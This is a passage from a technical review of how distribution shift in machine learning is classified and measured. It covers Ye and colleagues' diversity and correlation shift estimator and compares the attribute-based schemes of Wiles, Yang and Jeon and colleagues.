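The best guess for an image $x$ is the environment where it is more common, and this guess is right with probability $\max\{p(x),q(x)\}/(p(x)+q(x))$. Such images make up $(p(x)+q(x))/2$ of the pooled data. Multiplying the two and adding up over all images gives the formula. It equals 50% if the environments are identical and 100% if they have no images in common. (The theorem assumes that the image determines the label. In Colored MNIST it doesn't, so the 90% limit above comes from applying the same formula to pairs of image and label.)

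The theorem also states that a network can reach the limit only if its features preserve the differences between the two environments. For every image $x$ that is more common in one environment than in the other, the joint distribution of features and label must also differ between them at $z=g(x)$ for at least one label.

This is less than the method needs, because a network can preserve *a* difference without preserving its size. In the previous section's example, 60% of the training scans came from scanner A, 60% of the test scans came from scanner C, and the rest of both came from scanner B, giving a diversity shift of 0.6. If the scanner is unrelated to the diagnosis, a network that doesn't distinguish A from B can still reach the maximum accuracy of 80%. But its features would give a diversity shift of only 0.3, because only C would appear to be exclusive to one environment. In practice,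 Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by training with cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. A well-trained network should give scans from A a probability near 1 of being training data and scans from B a probability near 0.5, which requires it to distinguish the two scanners.

The network also cannot distinguish causal features from non-causal ones. Ye and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because under condition (1) causal features add nothing to either score. When that condition is false, the estimates can include changes involving causal features, which the definitions exclude. A new shape of airplane would count towards the measured diversity shift. If the labels of all the digits were swapped, the ideal estimate of correlation shift would be 1 instead of 0, because shape and label together would reveal the environment. A developer would probably want to know about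 both changes, but the two terms are not meant to cover them.

### From features to two scores

The rest of the procedure turns the eight-number features into estimates of the two integrals:

1. Pool the features from both environments and scale them to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Estimate the density of the training features, $\hat p$, of the test features, $\hat q$, and of the pooled features, $\hat w$. Ye and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and averages the curves.
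3. Draw $M=10{,}000$ random points $z_i$ from $\hat w$.
4. For diversity shift, use the points where $\hat p$ or $\hat q$ is below $10^{-12}$, which counts as absent.
5. For correlation shift, use the points where $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are both above $5\times10^{-4}$.

The estimate of diversity shift is then

$$\hat D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{step 4}}\frac{|\hat p(z_i)-\hat q(z_i)|}{\hat w(z_i)}$$

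The random points fall more often where the pooled data are dense, and dividing by $\hat w$ corrects for this. This technique is called importance sampling. Developers use the same weighting idea to correct covariate shift.

Correlation shift also requires $p(y\mid z)$, the probability of a label given the features. Since every label is equally common, Bayes' rule gives $p(y\mid z)=p_y(z)/(|Y|\,p(z))$, where $p_y$ is the density of the features among examples with label $y$ and $|Y|$ is the number of labels. Substituting this into the definition gives

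$$\hat D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2M|Y|}\sum_y\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{step 5}}\frac{1}{\hat w(z_i)}\left|\,\hat p_y(z_i)\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(z_i)}{\hat p(z_i)}}-\hat q_y(z_i)\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(z_i)}{\hat q(z_i)}}\,\right|$$

The two thresholds are far apart, so a point where the lower of the two densities is $10^{-6}$, for example, counts towards neither score. The higher threshold is also quite hard to reach in eight dimensions. If the scaled features were independent and normally distributed, their density would peak at $(2\pi)^{-4}$, or about $6.4\times10^{-4}$, and only about 0.01% of examples would be above the threshold. The estimated correlation shift would then be close to zero however much the labels changed. Real features must cluster much more tightly than this, or no dataset could have a high score, but a low score can still partly reflect the shape of the feature distribution.

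### Colour tests with known answers

Ye and colleagues checked the method on Colored MNIST, where the true shift is easy to calculate. They kept a single training environment, where colour disagrees with the label for 10% of the digits, and varied that percentage in the test data. In one further test, they left the percentage at 10% and made the test digits blue. The table compares their estimates with the values calculated from the definition and with two older measures of distribution shift.

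| Colour disagrees with label at test | Correlation shift by hand | Estimated correlation shift | Estimated diversity shift | EMD | NI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 10%, blue digits | 0 | 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.29 | 10.76 |

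The estimates fall as the true values fall, and they reach zero when there is no shift. They are consistently a little low, at 80% to 90% of the values calculated by hand, perhaps because the bell curves blur the boundary between red and green digits, which mixes their labels.

The estimated diversity shift for blue digits depends on the threshold. The amount of blue follows a truncated normal distribution between 0 and 1, centred on 0 in training and on 1 at test. Every amount of blue in that range is possible in both environments, so the strict definition gives a diversity shift of zero. The estimate of 0.93 is much closer to how different most people would say the two sets of pictures are.

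The earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance, barely changes as the correlation changes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many functions of the data, also barely changes, going from 0.01 to 0.00. A likely reason is that half of the digits are red either way, so the pictures themselves change very little. The Non-i.i.d. Index (NI) does change with the correlation, but it is 0.39 when nothing has changed, and a single number can't distinguish a moderate amount of one shift from a small amount of the other.

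Ye and colleagues conclude that EMD is insensitive to diversity shift as well. This seems harsh, since EMD rises from 0.06 to 0.29 when the digits turn blue, compared with a rise from 0.00 to 1.00 for MMD. The comparison also favors the new method, because Colored MNIST has exactly the kind of shift that method was designed to measure.

### The map of datasets

Ye and colleagues then applied the estimator to eleven datasets and plotted them with the two shifts as axes. The values below are averages over five runs with different starting weights and data splits. For the three variants of ImageNet, the original ImageNet is the training environment.

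| Dataset | What differs between environments | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slides | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
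| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that fool classifiers | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
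| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Training and test data drawn from the same distribution scored 0.00 on both axes. Most of the datasets lie on or near one of the axes, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation of the DomainBed result.

The pattern is real, but it is less of a discovery than it looks, for two reasons. First, the two shifts can't add up to more than 1, so a dataset like Terra Incognita, with a diversity shift of 0.92, has almost no room for correlation shift. Second, Ye and colleagues built two of the correlation-shift datasets themselves, choosing pictures from CelebA and NICO to imitate Colored MNIST. In the larger of their two NICO contrasts, for example, the first training environment has 400 forest pictures of animals and 10 of vehicles, while the test set has 10 of animals and 90 of vehicles. The map is therefore weak evidence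 of how often shifts of this kind occur in practice.

The ImageNet-R result is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' statement that the results match their intuition. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, much like the unfamiliar styles in PACS, yet its diversity shift is 0.06 and its correlation shift is more than three times as large. Office-Home also mixes clip art with photographs, and its diversity shift is only 0.17.

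Ye and colleagues list the number of pictures in each group of the artificial datasets, which allows another check. In NICO, animals appear in 3.7% of the training pictures on snow and 90% of the test pictures on snow. The proportion changes by the same amount for the other three backgrounds, so the correlation shift should be 0.86 if background is the only non-causal feature. The next table gives the equivalent figures for all three datasets under the 2022 formula and Ye and colleagues' revised formula from *OoDBench+*.

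| Dataset | 2022 formula, by hand | 2022 formula, estimate | Revised formula, by hand | Revised formula, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| CelebA | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| NICO | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

When calculated by hand, correlation shift is stronger in NICO than in the other two datasets under either formula. Yet NICO ranks last in the 2022 estimates, and in the revised estimates it is about level with CelebA and far below Colored MNIST. NICO's spurious feature is also the hardest to see. Colour in Colored MNIST is obvious, but for NICO a network has to learn what snow, forest, beach and grass look like from about 3,700 varied photographs. Whatever the network fails to recognise is missing from its features, so the estimator probably understates correlation shift in the realistic datasets where developers would most need an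 accurate estimate.

### How stable the estimates are

Neither shift can exceed 1, so the score of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is impossible, and the error of ±0.80 means that the results varied widely across the five runs. The problem arises in the last step, which calculates the shifts from the estimated densities $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. Each density integrates to 1, so an exact calculation would give shifts of at most 1. But the calculation uses random points, and if a few of these fall where $\hat w$ is much smaller than $\hat p$ or $\hat q$, dividing by $\hat w$ gives them very large weights.

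The same thing happened on PACS when Ye and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with three sizes of EfficientNet, another family of image networks. They measured diversity shift 20 times with each network, using five splits of the data and each of the four styles as the test environment.

| Network | Average | Lowest run | Highest run | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0 of 20 |
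| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.55 | 5 of 20 |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.68 | 6 of 20 |
| EfficientNet-b5 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 4 of 20 |

A quarter of the EfficientNet runs produced impossible values, but the averages are reasonably close, and the correlation shift was at most 0.02 in all 80 runs. The estimator is therefore reliable enough to identify PACS as a case of diversity shift, but not to determine whether the amount is 0.6 or 0.9.

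The measured correlation shift also depends on how long the network is trained. With EfficientNet-b0 on Colored MNIST, five runs of 500 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data) gave values between 0.16 and 0.77. After 1,000 epochs or more, every run gave a value between 0.79 and 0.98. Most of these are above the values calculated by hand, while most of the other networks gave values below them. An undertrained network misses some of the difference between environments, so a low score can result from either a small shift or too little training.

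Ye and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference between architectures. They base this on t-tests between six small fully connected networks and a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, with p-values of 0.66 and above. These p-values are inconsistent with the estimates. The smallest network gave correlation shifts between 0.77 and 0.83, and the largest fully connected one gave values between 0.62 and 0.68. A t-test on these ten estimates gives a p-value of about 0.00001, but the paper lists 0.70.

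Pooling each network's five diversity estimates, which are all practically zero, with its five correlation estimates reproduces the published p-value. Each sample then contains five values near 0 and five near 0.7, and this spread hides any difference between the networks. The same calculation reproduces the p-values for other pairs, so the published p-values were very likely calculated this way. The choice of network does affect the estimates, though only moderately if one looks just at the averages of the seven networks, which lie between 0.64 and 0.79.

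Ye and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for stability. They use neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how extremely wide networks learn, to show that the features follow a fixed differential equation as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The proof covers fully connected networks trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, but the estimator uses pretrained convolutional networks, trained with Adam for a limited number of steps, and a feature layer only eight units wide. Even if the theorem applied, it would cover only the features, and the impossible scores come from the integration afterwards.

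### Recalibrated results

Ye et al. (2022) used the same two thresholds for every dataset. In the later documentation for their code, they say these thresholds may not suit other datasets, and they add an option that adjusts them until the scores for data with no shift are close to zero. They also reworked the code to make the estimates more stable. The table shows how some of the results changed, with diversity shift before the slash and correlation shift after it.

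| Dataset | 2022 paper | Recalibrated, 2022 formula | Recalibrated, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.25 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.06 |

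Under the revised formula, Camelyon17 has a score within the possible range, and its error has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.19. PACS, Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST stay roughly where they were on the map. Office-Home has equally small amounts of diversity and correlation shift, although Ye and colleagues use it in their benchmark as one of four datasets dominated by diversity shift. DomainNet is clearly a mixture of both shifts.

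ImageNet-V2's correlation shift score changed the most. The original score of 0.49 was the most interesting number in the original paper because it seemed to explain the puzzling drop in accuracy. Recalibration halved the score, and it fell to 0.06 when Ye and colleagues then merged the 1,000 classes into 400 broader ones for *OoDBench+*.

They merged classes because ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class. The formula compares the densities $\hat p_y$ and $\hat q_y$ for each label, and ten points in eight dimensions give a very rough estimate of a density. Random errors make the two estimates differ even when the true densities are the same, and because the formula takes absolute values, these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Some of the fall in ImageNet-V2's score may come from the revised formula, but that formula changed the scores of Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO much less.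 Merging classes can also hide a real shift between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Still, the evidence that correlation shift explains the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is now weak.

### Using the estimator

The estimator needs labels for the test data to balance the classes, to use as an input to the network, and to estimate a density for each label. A developer who has enough labelled examples from a new hospital for this could instead measure the model's accuracy there or add the examples to the training set. Developers can therefore use the method to describe a benchmark or diagnose a failure after it happens, but not as an early warning.

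This limits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use the estimates to choose a training method. Developers would first have to label a sample of the deployment data, or else measure the shift between two hospitals they already know and hope that the next one differs in a similar way. The formula for diversity shift contains no labels, so a version that detects unfamiliar inputs without labels might be possible, but Ye and colleagues don't test one.

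Independent replications of the estimator are hard to find, but Ye and colleagues have applied it to two more datasets. They report a diversity shift of 0.21 and a correlation shift of 0.09 for fMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images, and 0.87 and 0.00 for SVIRO, a collection of car interior pictures.

The tabular study by Dimitriadis and colleagues, from November 2026, adopts the terms but doesn't use the estimator, which works only with separate classes, whereas the study's labels are numbers. They instead searched for hard regions using a simple stand-in model, and the choice of stand-in affected which datasets they could make difficult. On 12 of the 40 datasets they tried, both models they compared still predicted the held-out region fairly well, with an $R^2$ above 0.5. They suggest that measuring the shift more directly could improve their method.

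## Classifying by attributes: spurious, rare and unseen values

The estimator of Ye and colleagues has to detect the features that differ between two environments, and it can miss some. Wiles and colleagues instead start from attributes that have already been recorded, such as the colour of an object or the hospital where a scan was taken. They treat a distribution shift as a change in how often each combination of attributes occurs.

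### Attributes and a shared generator

In this framework, every image $x$ has attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, each with a finite number of possible values. One of them, $y^l$, is the label. For a mammogram, the label might be whether the patient has cancer, and another attribute might be the hospital. Hidden factors $z$ connect the attributes to the image, and averaging over these factors gives

$$p(x,y^{1:K})=p(y^{1:K})\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid y^{1:K})\,dz=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K})$$

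The last factor, $p(x\mid y^{1:K})$, is a generator that turns a list of attributes into an image. Wiles and colleagues assume that training and test data share this generator, so only the attribute distribution $p(y^{1:K})$ can change. The training data may contain fewer blue hearts than the test data, but blue hearts look the same in both.

The blue hearts come from their running example, a version of the dSprites dataset with coloured shapes. The label is the shape (heart, ellipse or square), and the other attribute is the colour (red, green or blue). In the test data, all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common. The table uses made-up numbers to show three ways a training set of 900 pictures could differ from this. Each cell gives the number of red, green and blue pictures.

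| Shape | Same as test | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 100 / 100 / 100 | 290 / 5 / 5 | 148 / 148 / 4 | 150 / 150 / 0 |
| Ellipse | 100 / 100 / 100 | 5 / 290 / 5 | 148 / 148 / 4 | 150 / 150 / 0 |
| Square | 100 / 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 / 290 | 148 / 148 / 4 | 150 / 150 / 0 |

A spurious correlation exists when an attribute $y^a$ is correlated with the label in training but independent of it at test. With only two attributes, this means that some pair of values satisfies

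$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a\mid y^l)>p_{\text{train}}(y^a)$$

In the table, 97% of the hearts are red, but only a third of all pictures are. Whether this does harm depends on which attribute is the label. A model that relies on colour will fail at predicting shape, but not at predicting colour.

Low-data drift means that some value $v$ is much rarer in training than at test:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a=v)\ll p_{\text{test}}(y^a=v)$$

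Here, blue makes up 1.3% of the training pictures and 33% of the test pictures. Unseen data shift is the extreme case:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a=v)=0,\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^a=v)>0$$

Wiles and colleagues also require the training data to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that a model has a chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter. Their definition therefore excludes the case where a model is trained only on photographs and then applied to sketches.

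To build the shifts, they vary a number $N$. For low-data drift, they keep only $N$ pictures with the rare values, and for unseen data shift they set $N$ to zero. For spurious correlation, they start with perfectly correlated pictures and add $N$ uncorrelated ones. Here $N$ has to be at least 1, because if every heart were red, every ellipse green and every square blue, nothing in the data would show whether the task was to recognise shapes or colours.

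Importance weighting can correct some of these shifts by giving each training picture a weight of $p_{\text{test}}(y^{1:K})/p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})$. In the spurious-correlation column, a blue heart gets a weight of 20 and a red heart a weight of 0.34. For unseen data shift the denominator is zero, so a developer has to alter the training pictures, for example by changing their colours, or use a representation learned from other data.

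### Does the scheme cover every shift?

Wiles and colleagues say that their types combine to describe any shift between a label and one other attribute. Their argument uses the two factors of the joint distribution:

$$p(y^l,y^a)=p(y^l\mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$$

Low-data drift and unseen data shift change $p(y^a)$, and spurious correlation changes $p(y^l\mid y^a)$. Changing these two factors can produce any joint distribution, but the three types are defined more narrowly than the factors. Suppose that 80% of the training pictures of each colour are hearts, 10% are ellipses and 10% are squares. Every colour is equally common and colour is independent of shape, so the data fit none of the three definitions, even though $p(y^l\mid y^a)$ differs from its test value of one third. This is ordinary label shift. One could call it low-data drift in the label, since the label is itself an attribute, but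 in the argument, low-data drift means a change in the *other* attribute.

The assumption that training and deployment share a generator rules out more shifts. Suppose the recorded attributes are the diagnosis and the hospital, and one hospital buys a new scanner. Its images now look different for the same diagnosis and hospital, so the generator has changed. A developer can restore the assumption by adding "scanner" to the list of attributes, which turns the change into an unseen data shift. Adding the stage of the disease, if someone records it, also works for the manifestation shift of Castro and colleagues, in which patients seek help later and have larger tumours. Wiles and colleagues allow the list to be extremely long, so in principle the assumption can nearly always be made true, but it may well be false for the short lists in real datasets.

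Changes in the labelling rule are harder to correct. If trainees outline tumours differently from senior radiologists, a developer could record who drew each outline. But a model should not learn to ignore this attribute, because the expected answer depends on it. Wiles and colleagues study noisy labels as a separate condition, not as a type of shift.

None of the three types is always a covariate shift or always a concept shift. If each picture clearly shows its shape and colour, $p(y^l\mid x)$ is the same in every column of the table, so all three are covariate shifts. But if a red picture is so blurred that it could equally well show a heart or an ellipse, $p(y^l\mid x)$ can change. The picture has a 98% probability of being a heart in the data with the spurious correlation, because nearly all red shapes there are hearts, but only 50% at test. The distribution of pictures within each class,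 $p(x\mid y^l)$, also changes, because hearts are no longer mostly red. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes the same general point, that a change in the proportions of subgroups may be neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

### Core features, attributes and classes

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) studies subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups change while the distribution within each group stays the same. A group is usually a combination of a label and an attribute value, such as "waterbird on land". If $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, the training distribution is the mixture $\sum_g\alpha_gP_g$ and the test distribution is $\sum_g\beta_gP_g$.

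The developer doesn't know the new proportions $\beta_g$, so Yang and colleagues look for the model with the lowest loss under the worst possible proportions. The average loss over several groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and it reaches that level when all the test data come from that group. Therefore

$$\min_f\max_{\beta}\sum_g\beta_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\min_f\max_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

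This is the reason that studies of subpopulation shift usually report worst-group accuracy.

To define types of shift, Yang and colleagues divide the input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label, and attributes $a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)}{p(x_{\text{core}},a)}\,p(y)$$

Applying the chain rule to the numerator and the denominator then splits the fraction in two:

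$$p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{p(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{p(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{p(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{p(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

In Colored MNIST, the digit is the core feature and colour is the attribute. Take a red 7 as an example. 75% of 7s and 50% of all digits have label 1, so the core term for label 1 is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. In the second training environment, 90% of the 7s with label 1 and 70% of all 7s are red, so the attribute term is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. At test these shares are 10% and 30%, so the attribute term is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

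| Environment | Core term | Attribute term | Class term | Chance that a red 7 has label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second training environment | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Test environment | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 25% |

The whole change is in the attribute term. Yang and colleagues define four basic types of shift, two of which they describe as a bias in that term:

| Type | In training | At test |
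|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlations | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a'\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $p(y)\gg p(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalisation | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$ for some values $a$ | Above zero for all values |

Three of these closely resemble the types of Wiles and colleagues, and class imbalance fills the gap that their scheme leaves for label shift.

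The formula is correct, but its terms don't separate the types as neatly as the table suggests, because a change in class proportions affects both the class term and the core term. Yang and colleagues disregard changes in the core term because they treat core features as invariant, but its denominator, $p(x_{\text{core}})$, depends on how common each class is. In the medical example from earlier sections, where a positive test is the core feature, the class term for disease rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the disease spreads, while the core term falls from 0.9/0.18, or 5, to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

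Attribute imbalance has a different problem, which is that a value can be rare without changing the attribute term. In the low-data column of the dSprites table, 1.3% of hearts are blue, and so are 1.3% of all pictures, so the attribute term is exactly 1 for both blue and red hearts. Yang and colleagues point out that the term is 1 whenever an attribute is independent of the label, yet they list lower confidence for rare values as a consequence of the formula. Rare values do cause trouble, but mainly because a model has few examples to learn from, which a formula for the true probabilities can't represent.

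The attribute term also equals 1 whenever the core features fully determine the label, because the label then adds no information about the attribute. Colored MNIST is an exception only because a quarter of its labels disagree with the digit. For clear photographs of birds, the definition of spurious correlations makes sense only if $x_{\text{core}}$ means the imperfect features that a network has learned.

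### Measuring the types from group counts

Yang and colleagues' measures can be calculated from the number of training examples in each group, without a neural network. For example, the Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird, and the attribute is the background.

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
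| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

For class and attribute imbalance, they use normalised entropy. Entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and dividing it by its maximum gives a score of 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one occurs:

$$\text{norm }H(Y)=\frac{H(Y)}{\log(\text{number of classes})}$$

Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the pictures, so $H(Y)=-0.232\log_2 0.232-0.768\log_2 0.768=0.78$ bits. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, so the normalised entropy is also 0.78. Lower values mean more imbalance. The same calculation for the background gives 0.82.

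For spurious correlations, they use normalised mutual information:

$$\text{norm }I(A;Y)=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad I(A;Y)=H(A)+H(Y)-H(A,Y)$$

The entropy of the four groups, $H(A,Y)$, is 1.07 bits, which leaves 0.54 bits of mutual information and a normalised score of 0.67. A score of 1 would mean perfect correlation. (Yang and colleagues list the mutual information as 0.37 because they give it in nats, a larger unit, while their entropies are in bits.)

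A dataset involves attribute generalisation if its test data contain a group that is absent from the training data. Waterbirds does not, because every combination of bird type and background appears in its training data.

These scores aren't independent, because four group shares that add up to 1 have only three free values. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of one class and, for each class, the share of examples whose attribute matches the label. In Waterbirds, 23% of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each type appear on the matching background. If a developer balanced the two classes and kept these 95% figures, half of the pictures would have a water background. The attribute imbalance in Waterbirds therefore results from the class imbalance and the correlation.

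Class imbalance can also hide a correlation. Yang and colleagues include a chest X-ray dataset, CXRMultisite, in which 90% of the scans with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of those without it come from another. The normalised mutual information between hospital and label is only 0.13, because only about 1.7% of the scans show pneumonia, which leaves little uncertainty about the label. If the classes were equally common, the same 90% pattern would give 0.53. A model could therefore gain a lot on the rare class by using the hospital as a shortcut, even though the score is low.

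Another problem is that the entropy and mutual information describe only the training data. If future patients have the same mixture of attributes and diseases as past ones, no shift has occurred, however extreme the scores. Yang and colleagues compare the training data with a balanced test distribution, but a model can do well on such a test without balanced training data. Pan and colleagues calculated the average group accuracy for 117,649 training mixtures in a simplified mathematical model. Balanced data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures gave about 91.8% or more.

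Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their correlation measure ignores how easily a model can infer the attribute from the input.

The types can also interact in small samples. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label. With $n$ examples of the rare class, this feature has the same value in all of them with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 in 16 for five examples. An image with 100 such features would have about six that seem to characterise the rare class by chance, so class imbalance can create apparent spurious correlations.

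### Several shifts at once

Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, all involving the same attribute and label. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, study combinations in which each shift affects a *different* attribute. They take the three types of Wiles and colleagues and define a concurrent shift as any set of at least two:

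$$\text{ConDS}=\big\{S\subseteq\{\text{SC},\text{LDD},\text{UDS}\}:|S|\ge 2\big\}$$

The abbreviations stand for spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. There are four such sets, namely three pairs and the full set.

Their version of dSprites has three possible values for each of four attributes: shape (which is the label), colour, size and background colour. This gives 81 combinations, all equally common in the test set. To combine a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift, in training they make the squares red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, and use only orange and green backgrounds, so purple backgrounds first appear in the test set. Size stays evenly distributed.

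Jeon and colleagues let 1% of the training examples break the correlation, so the task is still well defined. The other 99% cover only 18 of the 81 combinations. The count would be 27 with the spurious correlation alone and 54 with the unseen backgrounds alone.

They assign the shifts to the three non-label attributes in every possible way. Each of the three types of shift can be applied alone to any of the three attributes, which gives nine cases. Each of the three pairs of types can be assigned in six ways, which gives another 18, and all three types together can be assigned in six ways. They built all 33 cases for each of five datasets.

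An earlier study, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), similarly combined Ye and colleagues' two types of shift. It added coloured squares, whose colour correlated with the label, to datasets with unfamiliar kinds of test images.

Real data can be harder to sort. Jeon and colleagues cite iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, as an example of concurrent shifts. Its test pictures come from new camera locations, which they call an unseen data shift, and some animals are much rarer than others, which they call low-data drift. But the animal is the label, so Yang and colleagues would call the difference in rarity class imbalance. The definition of concurrent shifts also leaves out Waterbirds, where several types of shift affect one attribute, and cases where the same type affects several attributes.

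### How the schemes match

The next table compares the classical types of shift with the types in the three attribute- and feature-based schemes. For the Ye et al. scheme, it uses the 2022 formulas. The sign ≈ marks an approximate match, and a dash means the scheme has no counterpart.

| Change from training to test | Classical type | Ye and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
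|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute predicts the label in training but not at test | ≈ Covariate or concept shift | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlations |
| A rare attribute value becomes common | ≈ Covariate shift | — | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance |
| A new attribute value appears | ≈ Covariate shift | ≈ Diversity shift | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalisation |
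| A familiar value appears with a class for the first time | ≈ Covariate or concept shift | Correlation shift | ≈ Spurious correlation | Attribute generalisation |
| Only the class proportions change | Label shift | — | ≈ Low-data drift | Class imbalance |
| A new subtype of a familiar class appears | ≈ Covariate shift | — | ≈ Unseen data shift | ≈ Attribute generalisation |
| The labelling rule changes | Concept shift | — | — | — |

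Most of the matches with the classical types of shift are approximate because they depend on how clearly the input shows the label and the attribute, as with the blurred red shape. Diversity shift only approximately matches a new value because it also includes values that disappear and new combinations of non-causal features.

The first row covers correlations that disappear at test time. In Colored MNIST, the correlation reverses. This fully meets the definition of correlation shift but fits the other two definitions only loosely, because both require the attribute to be unrelated to the label at test time. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) connects the schemes with a definition that holds two things constant: the class proportions, as Ye and colleagues do, and the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and attribute, as Wiles and colleagues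 do. The correlation between label and attribute can then change in any direction.

The fourth row comes from NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 pictures from the training data and classified the result as attribute generalisation. All six contexts still appear in training, so Wiles and colleagues would not call any value unseen. Two papers can therefore report results on "unseen attributes" when one tests new backgrounds and the other tests familiar backgrounds with objects that did not appear against them in training.

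### Who chooses the attributes?

The schemes of Wiles et al., Yang et al. and Jeon et al. require someone to name the relevant attributes and record them for every example. Ye et al. avoid this by using a network to find the features.

Sometimes no suitable attribute exists. In Living17, a dataset that Yang and colleagues use, the test images show new subtypes of familiar classes of living things. The researchers found it difficult to identify the attribute, so they could not calculate its imbalance or its correlation with the label.

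The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has 40 recorded attributes. If each has two values, there are about a trillion combinations, almost all of which must be empty. Jeon and colleagues used just three attributes besides the label because the others left too few pictures. Yang and colleagues considered one attribute per dataset and warn that making a model rely less on one spurious attribute can make it rely more on another.

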